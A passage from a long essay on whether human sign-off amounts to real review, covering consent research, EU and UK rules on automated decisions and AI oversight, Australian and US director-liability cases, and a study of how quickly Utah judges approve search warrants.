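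To apply the scheme, someone has to find out what customers expect. Ayres and Schwartz began this work with a preliminary study of Facebook's user agreement. Their approach also treats a correct expectation as consent, so a customer who expects an arbitration clause and resents it would get no warning or help.

An AI drafting tool could use the same principle to point out passages that the signer probably wouldn't expect, although this would miss errors that look ordinary.

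### From shoppers to professionals

None of these researchers observed people whose job was to read the text. A lawyer who signs a court filing can charge for the time, may face a penalty for a false citation, and can change the draft. If people skip terms because reading them isn't worth the time, each of these differences should make the lawyer read more. Plaut and Bartlett's students spent longer on terms they could modify. The rate of one or two readers in a thousand is therefore not an estimate of how many lawyers or doctors read what they sign.

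The reasons people don't read terms may still apply to a doctor with a stack of similar forms, or a programmer who answers a coding agent's permission prompts all day. Either could easily decide that the forms or prompts all say the same thing. But repetition alone may not be enough to make people stop reading. In Plaut and Bartlett's survey, students who saw click-through agreements more often were no less likely to read them.

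A company's customers all receive the same licence, so the informed minority who read it carefully might in principle protect the rest. But a 30-page report is a single document, so if the manager who approves it skips a paragraph, careful managers at other companies cannot protect the client who relies on it.

An organisation can use the researchers' methods to check whether its staff read what they approve. It could plant errors in the text or set a quiz like the one in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*. A good score would be better evidence of reading than a click, but someone could score well without noticing that the text is wrong.

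## European law: consent that cannot be bundled and review that must be real

American courts usually hold customers to a form they accepted as a whole and never read. By contrast, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, a company cannot treat one acceptance of everything as consent to each use of a person's data. The GDPR also restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone, so courts and regulators have had to decide when a person's approval makes a decision a human one. The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, adds further rules on human oversight and review.

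### One click for several purposes

Consent is one of six legal grounds on which an organisation may use personal data. Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines it as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, the organisation must be able to show that the person consented. If the request for consent is part of a document that also covers other matters, such as a contract, the organisation must make the request clearly distinguishable from the rest.

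The GDPR's recitals, which explain the articles and help courts interpret them, address bundling more directly. Recital 32 says that silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent. Under Recital 43, consent is presumed not to be freely given if people cannot agree separately to different uses of their data where separate consent would be appropriate. For example, a shop might use a single tick box for consent to marketing emails and to sharing customers' details with other companies in its group. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, treats such consent as invalid for both purposes in its 2020 guidelines on consent.

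The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied these rules to an online lottery in *Planet49* (2019). Entrants typed their name and address above two tick boxes. One box, for advertising from sponsors, was empty, and nobody could enter without ticking it. The other was already ticked and allowed the company, Planet49, to install cookies, small files it used to track people's browsing. Planet49 argued that people who left that tick in place and pressed the button to enter had agreed to the cookies.

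The court disagreed. People might not have read the text beside the pre-ticked box, or even noticed the box, so leaving it ticked did not prove consent. Pressing the button showed only that they wanted to enter the lottery. Consent had to relate specifically to the particular use of their data, and the court would not infer it from an act with another purpose. It did not rule on whether the lottery could insist on consent to advertising, because the German court that referred the case had not asked.

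In *Orange Romania* (2020), a mobile phone company kept copies of its customers' identity documents. Its paper contracts contained a clause stating that the customer knew this and agreed. Sales staff asked customers orally, ticked the box beside the clause themselves and then had the customers sign. The Court of Justice held that the company had to prove consent to the copying, and that a signed contract did not prove it by itself, without some indication that the customer had read and understood the clause. The court also objected that customers who refused had to say so in writing on an extra form.

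The court came closer to requiring evidence of reading than the courts in any of the American click cases. But these customers had not ticked the box themselves, and the court did not hold that a customer's own tick in a clearly worded, initially empty box would need the same supporting evidence. The GDPR requires companies to inform people before they consent, but someone who ignores the information can still give valid consent.

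The French data protection regulator, the CNIL, considered a much larger bundle in January 2019, when it fined Google €50 million. People who created a Google account while setting up an Android phone had to tick one box for the terms of service and another for the data processing described in the privacy policy. The second box covered personalised advertising, speech recognition and other purposes together. Separate settings existed, but people had to press "More options" to find them, and personalised advertising was already switched on. The CNIL held that consent is specific only if people give it separately for each purpose. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in 2020.

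The CNIL sometimes allows one click to cover consent to several purposes. Its 2020 recommendation on cookies accepts an "Accept all" button if the website first lists the purposes, lets people choose among them and makes refusing everything just as easy. A person who presses the button could have consented to some purposes and not others. An office could design its approval screen in the same way, so that the manager could approve a report's background section but not its revenue figures. If the manager then pressed "Approve all", we would know that they had chosen not to separate the parts, but not whether they had read them.

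### When a human signature doesn't make a decision human

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions under which an organisation may take such a decision: it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Organisations that fit none of the exceptions have a strong incentive to show that a human took part.

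EU regulators anticipated that a company might hire someone just to approve automated decisions. Their guidelines, first adopted in 2017, do not count token human involvement. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note, that the reviewer must have both the authority and the competence to change the decision.

Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gave similar advice while the country was still an EU member. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they really assessed its output. The second condition matters because a high approval rate alone doesn't show that nobody reviewed the decisions.

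In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a person at a bank refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, supplied a poor automated score. When the applicant asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but would not reveal how it weighted the data. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

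The judges wanted to close a gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant could not then use the rules on automated decisions to get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The judges did not define "strongly", so it is unclear whether the ruling would cover a loan officer who studies every file and nearly always agrees with the score. The judgment also shows that looking at the final signature may not be enough, because a system the signer knew little about may already have settled the outcome.

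### The Uber drivers and the team in Kraków

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which had cost the drivers their income from the app. Uber said that staff on its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after receiving a signal of possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court rejected this defence because nobody at Uber had personal contact with the drivers or heard their side, and Uber did not show that the team's work was much more than a purely symbolic act. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver before deciding whether to make a deactivation permanent.

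The ruling reversed the lower court's finding, according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers. Uber lost because it could not show what the team in Kraków had done, so the ruling does not establish that the team approved cases without looking at them. A company with the same staff and better records might have won.

The drivers had asked Uber for information about the decisions, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found Uber had wrongly refused three of the four requests. According to Metikoš, the court's linked rulings on Uber and its competitor Ola required companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons.

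Metikoš calls the rulings a partial victory, because the court gave the right to an explanation only to people subject to solely automated decisions. That excludes people whose cases a human decided with crucial help from an algorithm. He prefers the reading of Austria's regulator, which granted a request for an explanation in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. His criticism points to a weakness in the court's test, which treats a decision as either solely automated or not, although human involvement comes in degrees. A reviewer who does just enough to count can deprive a driver of an explanation, even if the decision rests mostly on the algorithm's output.

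In a much larger Uber case, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026 over incidents from 2018 to 2022, after complaints from French drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the authority found a complete absence of human intervention when Uber suspended accounts for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently closed them because of low customer ratings. Uber disputes this. It says that its policies include human reviews and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has appealed. If the judges accept that people reviewed some of the cases, they may have to ask, as the court did in 2023,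 whether those reviews were meaningful.

### Britain's statutory test

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour.

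The change took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes it as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Organisations must give people information about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. In Britain, then, an organisation whose reviewer turns out to have approved decisions without really assessing them may not have broken the law if it had these safeguards in place. But an organisation that believed a human was making its decisions might well not have set them up.

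ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from 31 March, explains what the regulator expects of a reviewer. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

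Most of this list corresponds to what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. It includes little about their other two conditions, so applying it would not reveal that a well-trained reviewer is too tired to concentrate or has a bonus that depends on speed.

The ICO wants the reviewer to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. It considers occasional spot checks insufficient because the unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. Suppose a manager rejects 50 loan applications with one click after studying only ten of the files. On the ICO's reasoning, the other 40 rejections are automated decisions, regardless of what is recorded in the approval log. A manager who had studied all 50 files could presumably still confirm the rejections with one click.

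Designing the system or typing in its data does not count as human involvement in its decisions. In the ICO's example of a human decision, software flags an employee's late arrivals, but a human resources manager reviews the attendance data and decides whether to issue a warning. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human was involved.

The regulator has not yet finalised this position. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Practice seems to fall well short of the draft. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers about AI in recruitment and concluded that many were probably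 relying on solely automated decisions.

### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The GDPR and its British version regulate the use of personal data. The AI Act regulates AI systems themselves, so its main rule on oversight, Article 14, begins with their design. It applies to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. The companies that supply such systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

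- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for signs of malfunction
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

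An overseer could have all these abilities and still approve a batch of outputs without looking at them. Article 14 requires a specific act of review only for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by facial recognition. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, border control, migration or asylum if the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

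Real review is also hard to prove. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, Phiri (2026) imagines a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, many hospitals could show the override, but far fewer could show what was on the screen or whether the clinician had been in a position to intervene. Royce Priem points out in a reply that nobody can reconstruct these facts afterwards unless a system captured them at the time. The discussion offers no data on how many organisations have this problem. Agreement would be even harder to reconstruct than an override, because it leaves no change in the result.

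Article 14 does not bind anyone yet, because an amendment to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Text that needs no AI label

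Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets a stricter requirement for the review itself. It covers text that an organisation generates or alters with AI and publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The organisation must disclose that AI was involved unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A publisher that takes full responsibility for a text nobody reviewed still has to label it.

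The European Commission (2026) explains the exemption in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, published on 20 July. A listed company that puts an AI-assisted report for investors on its website needs a label or a proper review, but a consultant who sends AI-assisted compliance advice to one client needs neither, because the text is not published. Whether the manager's 30-page report needs a label or review depends on who receives it.

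The Commission defines human review as a "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. It must at least include checking the facts. Spelling checks, automated reviews and cursory approvals by an editor who has not engaged with the substance do not qualify. In one of the Commission's examples, a website must label its AI-written articles because a second AI system reviews and edits them and a human editor then gives them only a superficial grammar check.

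The exemption also stops applying if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor signs off. A manager who approves a report and then asks an AI tool to shorten the summary would have to read the new summary before publishing. This rule would be easy to break by accident in many offices, since people often leave polishing until last.

It is less clear how thorough the fact-checking has to be. A 30-page report may contain hundreds of figures, and the definition does not set a minimum time or specify whether checking a sample is enough. The natural reading is that the reviewer should check the facts throughout. But the Commission lets publishers rely on professional standards to demonstrate compliance, so a publisher could argue that its profession normally checks only the important facts.

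Publishers can also follow the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports that signatories commit to have policies for human review or editorial control before publication and to ensure that someone holds editorial responsibility. Media companies may use their existing procedures. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* reports that the Commission and the European AI Board accept the code as a way to demonstrate compliance.

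An editorial policy is weak proof that anyone reviewed a particular article, and under the Commission's guidelines, merely having one is not enough. A publisher under investigation would do better to produce the editor's corrections, or a list of the claims someone checked and the sources they used. A log of approvals would mainly help with the other condition, by showing who took responsibility.

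### How the tests compare

The table shows how each rule would treat a single approval of many parts. The entries for Article 22 in the EU and Britain are inferences from the guidance, which does not specifically discuss batches.

| Rule | What it requires | Can one approval cover many parts? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR consent | A distinct choice for each purpose | Yes, if the person could have chosen separately |
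| GDPR Article 22 | More than token involvement, by someone able to change the decision | Yes, if the reviewer assessed each decision |
| British law, in the ICO's draft guidance | Meaningful involvement in every decision | Yes, if the reviewer assessed each decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to understand, override and stop the system | Not addressed, except that two people must verify each biometric match |
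| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Examination of the substance, and editorial responsibility | Yes, for the version that the reviewer examined |

The consent rules concern the moment of acceptance. People may agree to personalised advertising for a bad reason or for no reason, but the regulator looks at whether they had a real choice. The rules on decisions and published text mainly concern the work someone did before approving. Splitting an approval into parts can therefore fix a defect in consent, but it cannot make up for a token review.

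The European rules also put more of the burden of proof on the organisation. Orange had signed contracts and Uber had a review team, but neither company's evidence satisfied the judges. In an American dispute over terms, a company usually needs to prove only that it gave clear notice and that the user clicked.

### Do more boxes mean more thought?

A common objection to separate consents is that people click through those without thinking too, and regulators accept that this happens. The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines describe "click fatigue", in which people receive so many consent requests that they stop reading them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the cookie rules for much the same reason. Websites would have to let people refuse with a single click and, after a refusal, wait at least six months before asking again. People would eventually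 be able to set their preferences once, in their browser.

There is some evidence that separate choices still make a difference. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) showed 40 people different consent pop-ups as they browsed. Consent fell by 8 to 20 percentage points when the first page offered more detailed choices, and rose by 22 to 23 points when it had no button for refusing. This doesn't show that people given more choices read more carefully, since some may have refused only because accepting had become more trouble.

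The same doubt applies to an office that replaces one "Approve" button with a separate button for each of a report's 40 AI-made parts. A manager in a hurry could press all 40 without reading anything. The separate buttons would at least produce records that could reveal this, which a single click would not. If each part needs three minutes, a proper review takes two hours, so an auditor who saw 40 approvals five seconds apart would know that it didn't happen.

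## Company directors who approved accounts without reading them closely

Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not show what its reviewers had done. The judge knew far more about the review in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), a Federal Court of Australia case about company accounts, because each director testified about what he had read. It is usually called the Centro case, after the shopping-centre group that the directors ran.

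On 6 September 2007 the directors unanimously approved the annual accounts of two linked businesses, Centro Properties and Centro Retail. By law they had to declare that, in their opinion, the accounts followed accounting standards and gave a true and fair view. Centro Properties reported about $1.1 billion of short-term borrowings (broadly, those due within a year), but the correct figure was $2.6 billion. Centro Retail reported none and should have reported $598 million. The accounts also left out guarantees that Centro Properties had given after the financial year ended, including one for US$1.75 billion of an associated company's debt.

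Investors use the short-term figure to judge whether a company might run out of cash. In December 2007 Centro Properties announced that it was still negotiating to refinance $1.3 billion of debt, cut its earnings forecast and cancelled a payment to investors. Its securities, which had last closed at $5.70, closed at $1.36 that day.

The corporate regulator, ASIC, sued seven directors and the chief financial officer, who admitted most of the case against him. Justice Middleton found that all seven directors had failed to take the care the law required, although nobody had accused them of dishonesty and he called them intelligent, experienced and conscientious.

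### What the directors had read

Brian Healey, the chairman, signed the full accounts of Centro Properties without reading them, although he had looked at the balance sheet in a shorter version of them. Peter Goldie tried to follow the preliminary accounts as a meeting went through them page by page, but did not have time to read each page. Paul Cooper read the accounts in full. James Hall, a qualified accountant and former chief financial officer, went to the head office on two days to read the full accounts of both businesses and of more than ten related entities.

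None of the directors questioned the debt figures, though Healey and Cooper each knew that Centro Properties had around $2.5 billion of debt due within the year. Cooper testified that he did not connect this with the balance sheet. He expected the numbers to be right because accountants, executives and auditors had reviewed them, and because they had been right in the past. This closely resembles automation bias, except that Cooper was relying on people rather than a machine.

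A note in the accounts themselves contained the rule that exposed the mistake: borrowings counted as current, or short-term, unless the group had an unconditional right to put off repayment for at least 12 months. Nothing in the board papers suggested that Centro had such a right. The directors expected the banks to renew the loans, as they always had, but that expectation did not give Centro a right to delay repayment.

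Hall and Cooper failed along with Healey, so in this case even a perfect record of what each person had read would not have shown whether the review was adequate. The judge wanted the directors to compare the accounts with what they already knew about the company, which a person can fail to do even while reading every line.

### Why the defences failed

The directors argued that they had too much to read. Their monthly board papers were usually about 450 pages long. One set had more than 1,180 pages, and the information about Centro Retail's debts that ASIC relied on was on two of those pages. Justice Middleton replied that a board controls what it receives, and that this one could have asked for less or taken more time. He accepted that volume might excuse a lapse over a less significant document, but not over the accounts.

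Their other main defence was that they had relied on capable people, and the judge accepted nearly all the facts behind it. Centro had a qualified chief financial officer, and PwC, a leading audit firm, had cleared the accounts. Nothing had suggested that either was unreliable. Managers and auditors had also found a $1.1 billion error of the same kind in the preliminary accounts and corrected it without telling the directors. An experienced auditor testified that non-executive directors, who do not work in the business day to day, rarely spot a breach of accounting standards.

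The defence failed because the law requires the directors themselves to approve the accounts. They could leave the preparation to others, but they had to form their own opinion of the result. If trusting the managers and auditors had been enough, the directors' approval would have added nothing to the checks those people had already made.

The directors cited a 2010 New Zealand decision about Feltex, a carpet company whose accounts had also misclassified a bank debt. The judge in that case held that the directors were entitled to rely on specialists and called it utterly unrealistic to expect them to apply complex accounting standards themselves. Justice Middleton agreed that directors need not master the standards, but said that ASIC was asking for less. The Centro directors only had to notice that the figures looked wrong and ask about them.

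The mistake may look more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time, and the auditors had missed most of it. But unlike many reviewers, the directors already knew about the loans from months of board papers, and the accounts stated the rule for classifying them.

The guarantees are a harder example because the accounts omitted them, so there was no wrong figure to notice. The directors argued that it is much easier to comment on what a document contains than to search one's memory for what it omits. The judge held that the guarantees were so large that directors who knew of them should have asked about them. The auditors' records would not have helped, because a PwC checklist completed 12 days after the board meeting listed the four guarantees and wrongly noted that the accounts had disclosed them.

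The directors also failed to notice that a declaration required by law was missing. Before they could make their own declaration, the chief executive and chief financial officer had to declare that, in their opinion, the accounts complied with the standards. The letter the board received instead acknowledged that directors and management were responsible for ensuring compliance. The judge counted this oversight as a further breach, even though he accepted that the non-executives were entitled to trust the lawyers and accountants who had handled the letter.

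### What directors must understand for themselves

Under the ruling, directors must read and understand the financial statements. They need to know that accounts separate short-term from long-term debts, and that a company must disclose important events that occur after its financial year ends. They must check whether the statements fit what they know, or should know, about the business, and ask about anything that does not. They do not have to audit the books, verify every figure or know every accounting standard.

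Justice Middleton quoted a 1991 judgment about another company. The judge in that case thought an adult of normal intelligence who knew the business in general terms could draw the main conclusions from its accounts in half an hour. Each document requires only modest effort under this standard, but the standard is the same for every director, so a retailer on the board cannot leave the balance sheet to the accountant.

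### One signature, two duties

American law on public offerings explicitly divides the signed document into parts. A company selling shares or bonds to the public generally has to file a registration statement describing its business and finances. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a false statement or omission in it that matters to them. Those they can sue include everyone who signed it, all the directors, the banks that underwrite the sale, and any professional who agreed to be named as having prepared or certified a part.

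A director has a defence, but what they must prove depends on the part that was wrong:

- For a part that rests on a named expert's authority, such as audited accounts, the director must show that they did not believe it was false and had no reasonable ground to believe so. They need not have investigated it.
- For any other part, the director must show that they made a reasonable investigation and then had reasonable ground to believe, and did believe, that the part was true.

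In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp* (1968), a federal trial court in New York applied these tests to a bowling-alley builder that had sold bonds in 1961 and gone bankrupt the next year. The audited figures for 1960, later unaudited figures and the description of the business all contained errors.

One director, a banker named Auslander, had joined the board about a month before the sale. He signed two signature pages, neither attached to a document, and did not realise that the first was for a registration statement. When he signed the second, he glanced at an earlier version of the statement that someone had passed around the meeting, and two company officers assured him that everything was in order.

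The court held that Auslander had a defence for the audited figures, because he trusted the auditors and had no reason to doubt them. He had none for the rest, which he had not investigated. He had thought the auditors were responsible for all the figures, and a careful reading would have corrected him. The court also rejected the idea that the whole document rested on expert authority because lawyers had drafted it. (Lawyers who sign court filings have a personal duty of their own.)

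Auslander's signature was therefore acceptable for one part of the document and not for another, although he had read neither part properly. His defence for the audited figures shows only that he was allowed to rely on someone else's review.

### When warning signs end reliance

The right to rely on an expert has limits. BarChris's treasurer knew facts that made some of the audited figures wrong, so the court did not let him use his reliance on the auditors as a defense.

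The same New York court developed this point in *In re WorldCom* (2004), a case about banks that had underwritten bonds for a telecoms company with fraudulent accounts. The law firm Weil explains that companies with standing permission to issue securities can complete a sale in days or even hours, which leaves underwriters little time to investigate. The court held that underwriters could not simply rely on audited accounts if there were red flags that the accounts were unreliable. WorldCom had reported lower costs relative to revenue than its main competitors, and the judge left a jury to decide whether that should have made the banks investigate further.

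Australian law similarly lets directors rely on others unless they know, or with ordinary care would know, facts that make reliance unreasonable. The Centro ruling went further, because the judge found no warning sign about the accountants or auditors and still held the directors liable. The accounts did, however, contradict what the directors themselves knew. Under section 11, that knowledge might also have given them reasonable ground to believe the audited figures were false.

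Both bodies of law assess an approval part by part and allow reliance only on an identified source whom the signer has reason to consider competent. A manager who approves a 30-page report could rely on the company's auditor for the audited revenue figure, but not on a vague belief that someone in finance had checked everything else. Auslander made roughly the mistake of relying on such a belief.

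### Could an AI system be a source to rely on?

Section 11 of the US Securities Act makes it difficult to treat an AI system as an expert. Its experts are people whose profession gives authority to what they say, who consent to being named and whom investors can sue. An AI system can't give consent or pay damages. If drafting by lawyers does not turn a whole document into an expert's work, drafting by AI presumably does not either.

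Australia's general test leaves more room for relying on AI. An earlier judgment quoted in the Centro case lists factors that help determine whether reliance is reasonable, including whether the task may properly be delegated, how risky the transaction is, what inquiries the director made, and whether the director honestly believes the delegate is trustworthy and competent. A company could test how often an AI system correctly extracts loan dates from the company's contracts. It might then know more about the system's competence at that task than most directors know about their accountants' competence. Directors also already rely on spreadsheets for arithmetic, so it would be odd to refuse to rely on a well-tested tool.

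Directors can reasonably rely on an auditor because the auditor is competent and also answers for the work, and so has a reason to be careful. They could more plausibly rely on a named employee than on an AI system directly, if the employee tested the system, checked its output and vouched for a particular part of the document. This would work only if the employee really did the checking. Even then, after Centro, the directors would still have to read the accounts.

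The most relevant recent authority is *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), about the casino company Star Entertainment. According to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, the court held that the former chief executive and the former chief legal and risk officer had breached their duties over money-laundering and criminal risks, but dismissed the case against seven non-executive directors. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that the non-executives were entitled to rely on those two executives to report serious risks, which neither did. Some of the relevant information was in appendices to the board papers or understated in the chief executive's reports, and nothing had happened to end the non-executives' right to rely on management. The Centro directors, by contrast, already knew about the debts and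 had a specific legal duty to approve the document that misreported them.

Justice Michael Lee had little sympathy for the argument that the papers were too long. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *AI and board reporting* quotes his description of the modern board pack as "an electronic publishing project", with summaries on top of summaries. He also acknowledged that directors now commonly use AI informally to get through board packs. Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context* reports that he saw "considerable potential" in this but warned against AI summaries as a substitute for careful reading and questioning. AAP's *Warning to boards as ex Star boss raked over the coals* quotes him as writing that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment".

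These remarks were brief, as the Governance Institute of Australia notes, and did not decide whether any particular director had relied too heavily on AI. Law firms have nevertheless based definite advice on the case. In *The unread board pack* (2026), Maddocks advises directors that relying on an AI summary does not remove their duties or potential liability, and recommends formal policies on its use.

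The Centro accounts show one reason to be cautious about summaries. An accurate summary of Centro Retail's balance sheet would have reported no short-term borrowings, because the balance sheet showed none. If the summary had left out the note on how the group classified its debts, the directors would have lost their best clue to the error. An AI system would have been more useful if someone had asked it to compare the accounts with the previous year's board papers and list any contradictions. It might have found the missing $1.5 billion, and the directors could then have asked management to explain it.

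## Judges who sign warrants and orders drafted by others

The Centro directors had to explain in court what they had read before they approved the accounts. American judges also approve documents that other people wrote, such as search warrants from the police and rulings from one side's lawyers, but almost nobody can make them explain what they read. Researchers have looked for other evidence in computer logs and the documents themselves.

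### Three minutes per warrant

To get a search warrant, American police must usually show *probable cause*, a reasonable basis for believing that they will find evidence of a crime. An officer writes the supporting facts in a sworn statement called an affidavit, and a neutral judge decides whether they are enough.

Judges in Utah review warrant applications online. The officer fills in a template, and the system records to the second when the judge on duty opens the application and when the judge decides. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, used these times to study 33,465 applications that about 120 judges reviewed between March 2017 and January 2020. The median review took three minutes, and more than one in ten took a minute or less. Judges approved 93% of applications on the first submission and 98% eventually, not counting those that officers withdrew.

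A careful judge might properly approve nearly all of these warrant applications. Probable cause is a low standard, and officers who want quick approval have good reason to learn what judges accept. Many applications are also routine. About a fifth of those that judges approved concerned suspected drunk drivers, and such applications often differ only in names, dates and places.

The judges denied some applications, and the median denial took almost seven minutes, more than twice as long as the median approval, although judges may have spent part of that time writing the reason for the denial. Some judges approved nearly every application, while others approved less than 80%. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Máximo Langer notes that the researchers don't accuse judges of simply rubber-stamping every warrant, but he finds their concerns about the speed of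 review persuasive.

### Did longer applications take longer?

If judges read affidavits in full, longer ones should take more time. De Figueiredo and his colleagues found almost no correlation between length and review time, with a coefficient of 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* quotes de Figueiredo as saying this suggests that judges are "only doing a perfunctory reading".

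Judges and academics who saw the early results suggested other explanations, so the researchers tested them. Leaving out drunk-driving cases raised the median approval time only from 2 minutes 50 seconds to 3 minutes 11 seconds. Leaving out resubmitted applications added three seconds, and leaving out affidavits that closely matched another one slightly lowered the median. The researchers also used a language model to pick out the part of each affidavit that stated the facts, but the length of that part was no better at predicting how long the judge took.

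However, the weak correlation is less telling than it looks. A few extreme values can swamp a correlation of this kind, and one approval in the data took 43 hours, presumably because the judge was mostly doing something else. When the researchers controlled for other factors, such as the type of crime and the judge's experience, length did predict review time, with every 600 extra words adding about a minute. The medians for different types of crime also suggest that longer affidavits took longer:

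| Approved applications | Median length | Median review time | Rough pace, in words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 979 words | 2 min 50 s | 350 |
| Motor vehicle crimes | 659 words | 1 min 58 s | 340 |
| Violent crimes | 1,190 words | 3 min 17 s | 360 |
| Vice and morals crimes | 1,416 words | 3 min 49 s | 370 |
| Approved within a minute | 1,008 words | 43 s | 1,400 |

The last column divides one median by the other. Adults typically read nonfiction at about 240 words a minute, though judges probably read legal documents faster. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved. That estimate depends on how fast an experienced judge can read, and it matters less if the judge skipped only standard wording and the officer's qualifications. The median affidavit had 465 words of facts, which an ordinary reader could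 finish in two minutes. A judge who went straight to the facts could read them properly in three minutes and have a minute left to think.

The fastest approvals are harder to defend. The last row of the table excludes drunk-driving cases and resubmissions, but its affidavits were about as long as the rest. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time "no-knock" search, in which police enter without announcing themselves. The affidavit contained nearly 2,700 words of dense factual argument, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it in that time.

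### What the judges missed

The researchers also read 231 approved applications chosen at random, and another 40 from the fastest group. Several had weak grounds. In one, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and wanted DNA samples from two suspects, but the affidavit did not explain how the DNA would help. In another, an officer who wanted to search a phone entered "a rose gold iPhone" in the space for the premises. The judge approved the application in 39 seconds. The resulting warrant did not name the phone's owner so, taken literally, it allowed police to seize anyone's rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector.

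These examples show that judges missed errors, but not how often judges catch them. The researchers did not report how many of the 271 applications should have failed, and they could not obtain copies of the applications that judges had denied.

The timestamps normally show the longest time a judge can have spent on an application, since the judge may have done other things while the file was open. They don't show which parts the judge read, or whether the judge had already discussed the case with the officer, though this is apparently rare. Some judges said the software had kicked them out mid-review. The researchers found no sign that this restarted the clock, but they say their data probably wouldn't show it. The records also don't identify the judge who denied an application, so de Figueiredo and colleagues had to work out who was probably on duty. This makes their comparisons of judges'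 approval rates less certain than the review times.

Giving judges more time to read would not solve every problem. In March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot and killed Breonna Taylor after breaking into her home with a warrant. The judge had reportedly signed five no-knock warrants in 12 minutes. According to de Figueiredo and his colleagues, investigations later showed that the officers who applied had lied under oath. A careful judge with only the officers' account might well have believed the lies. But careful reading could have revealed that the affidavit contained little or no evidence that Taylor or her boyfriend was dangerous or likely to destroy evidence, which a no-knock warrant requires.

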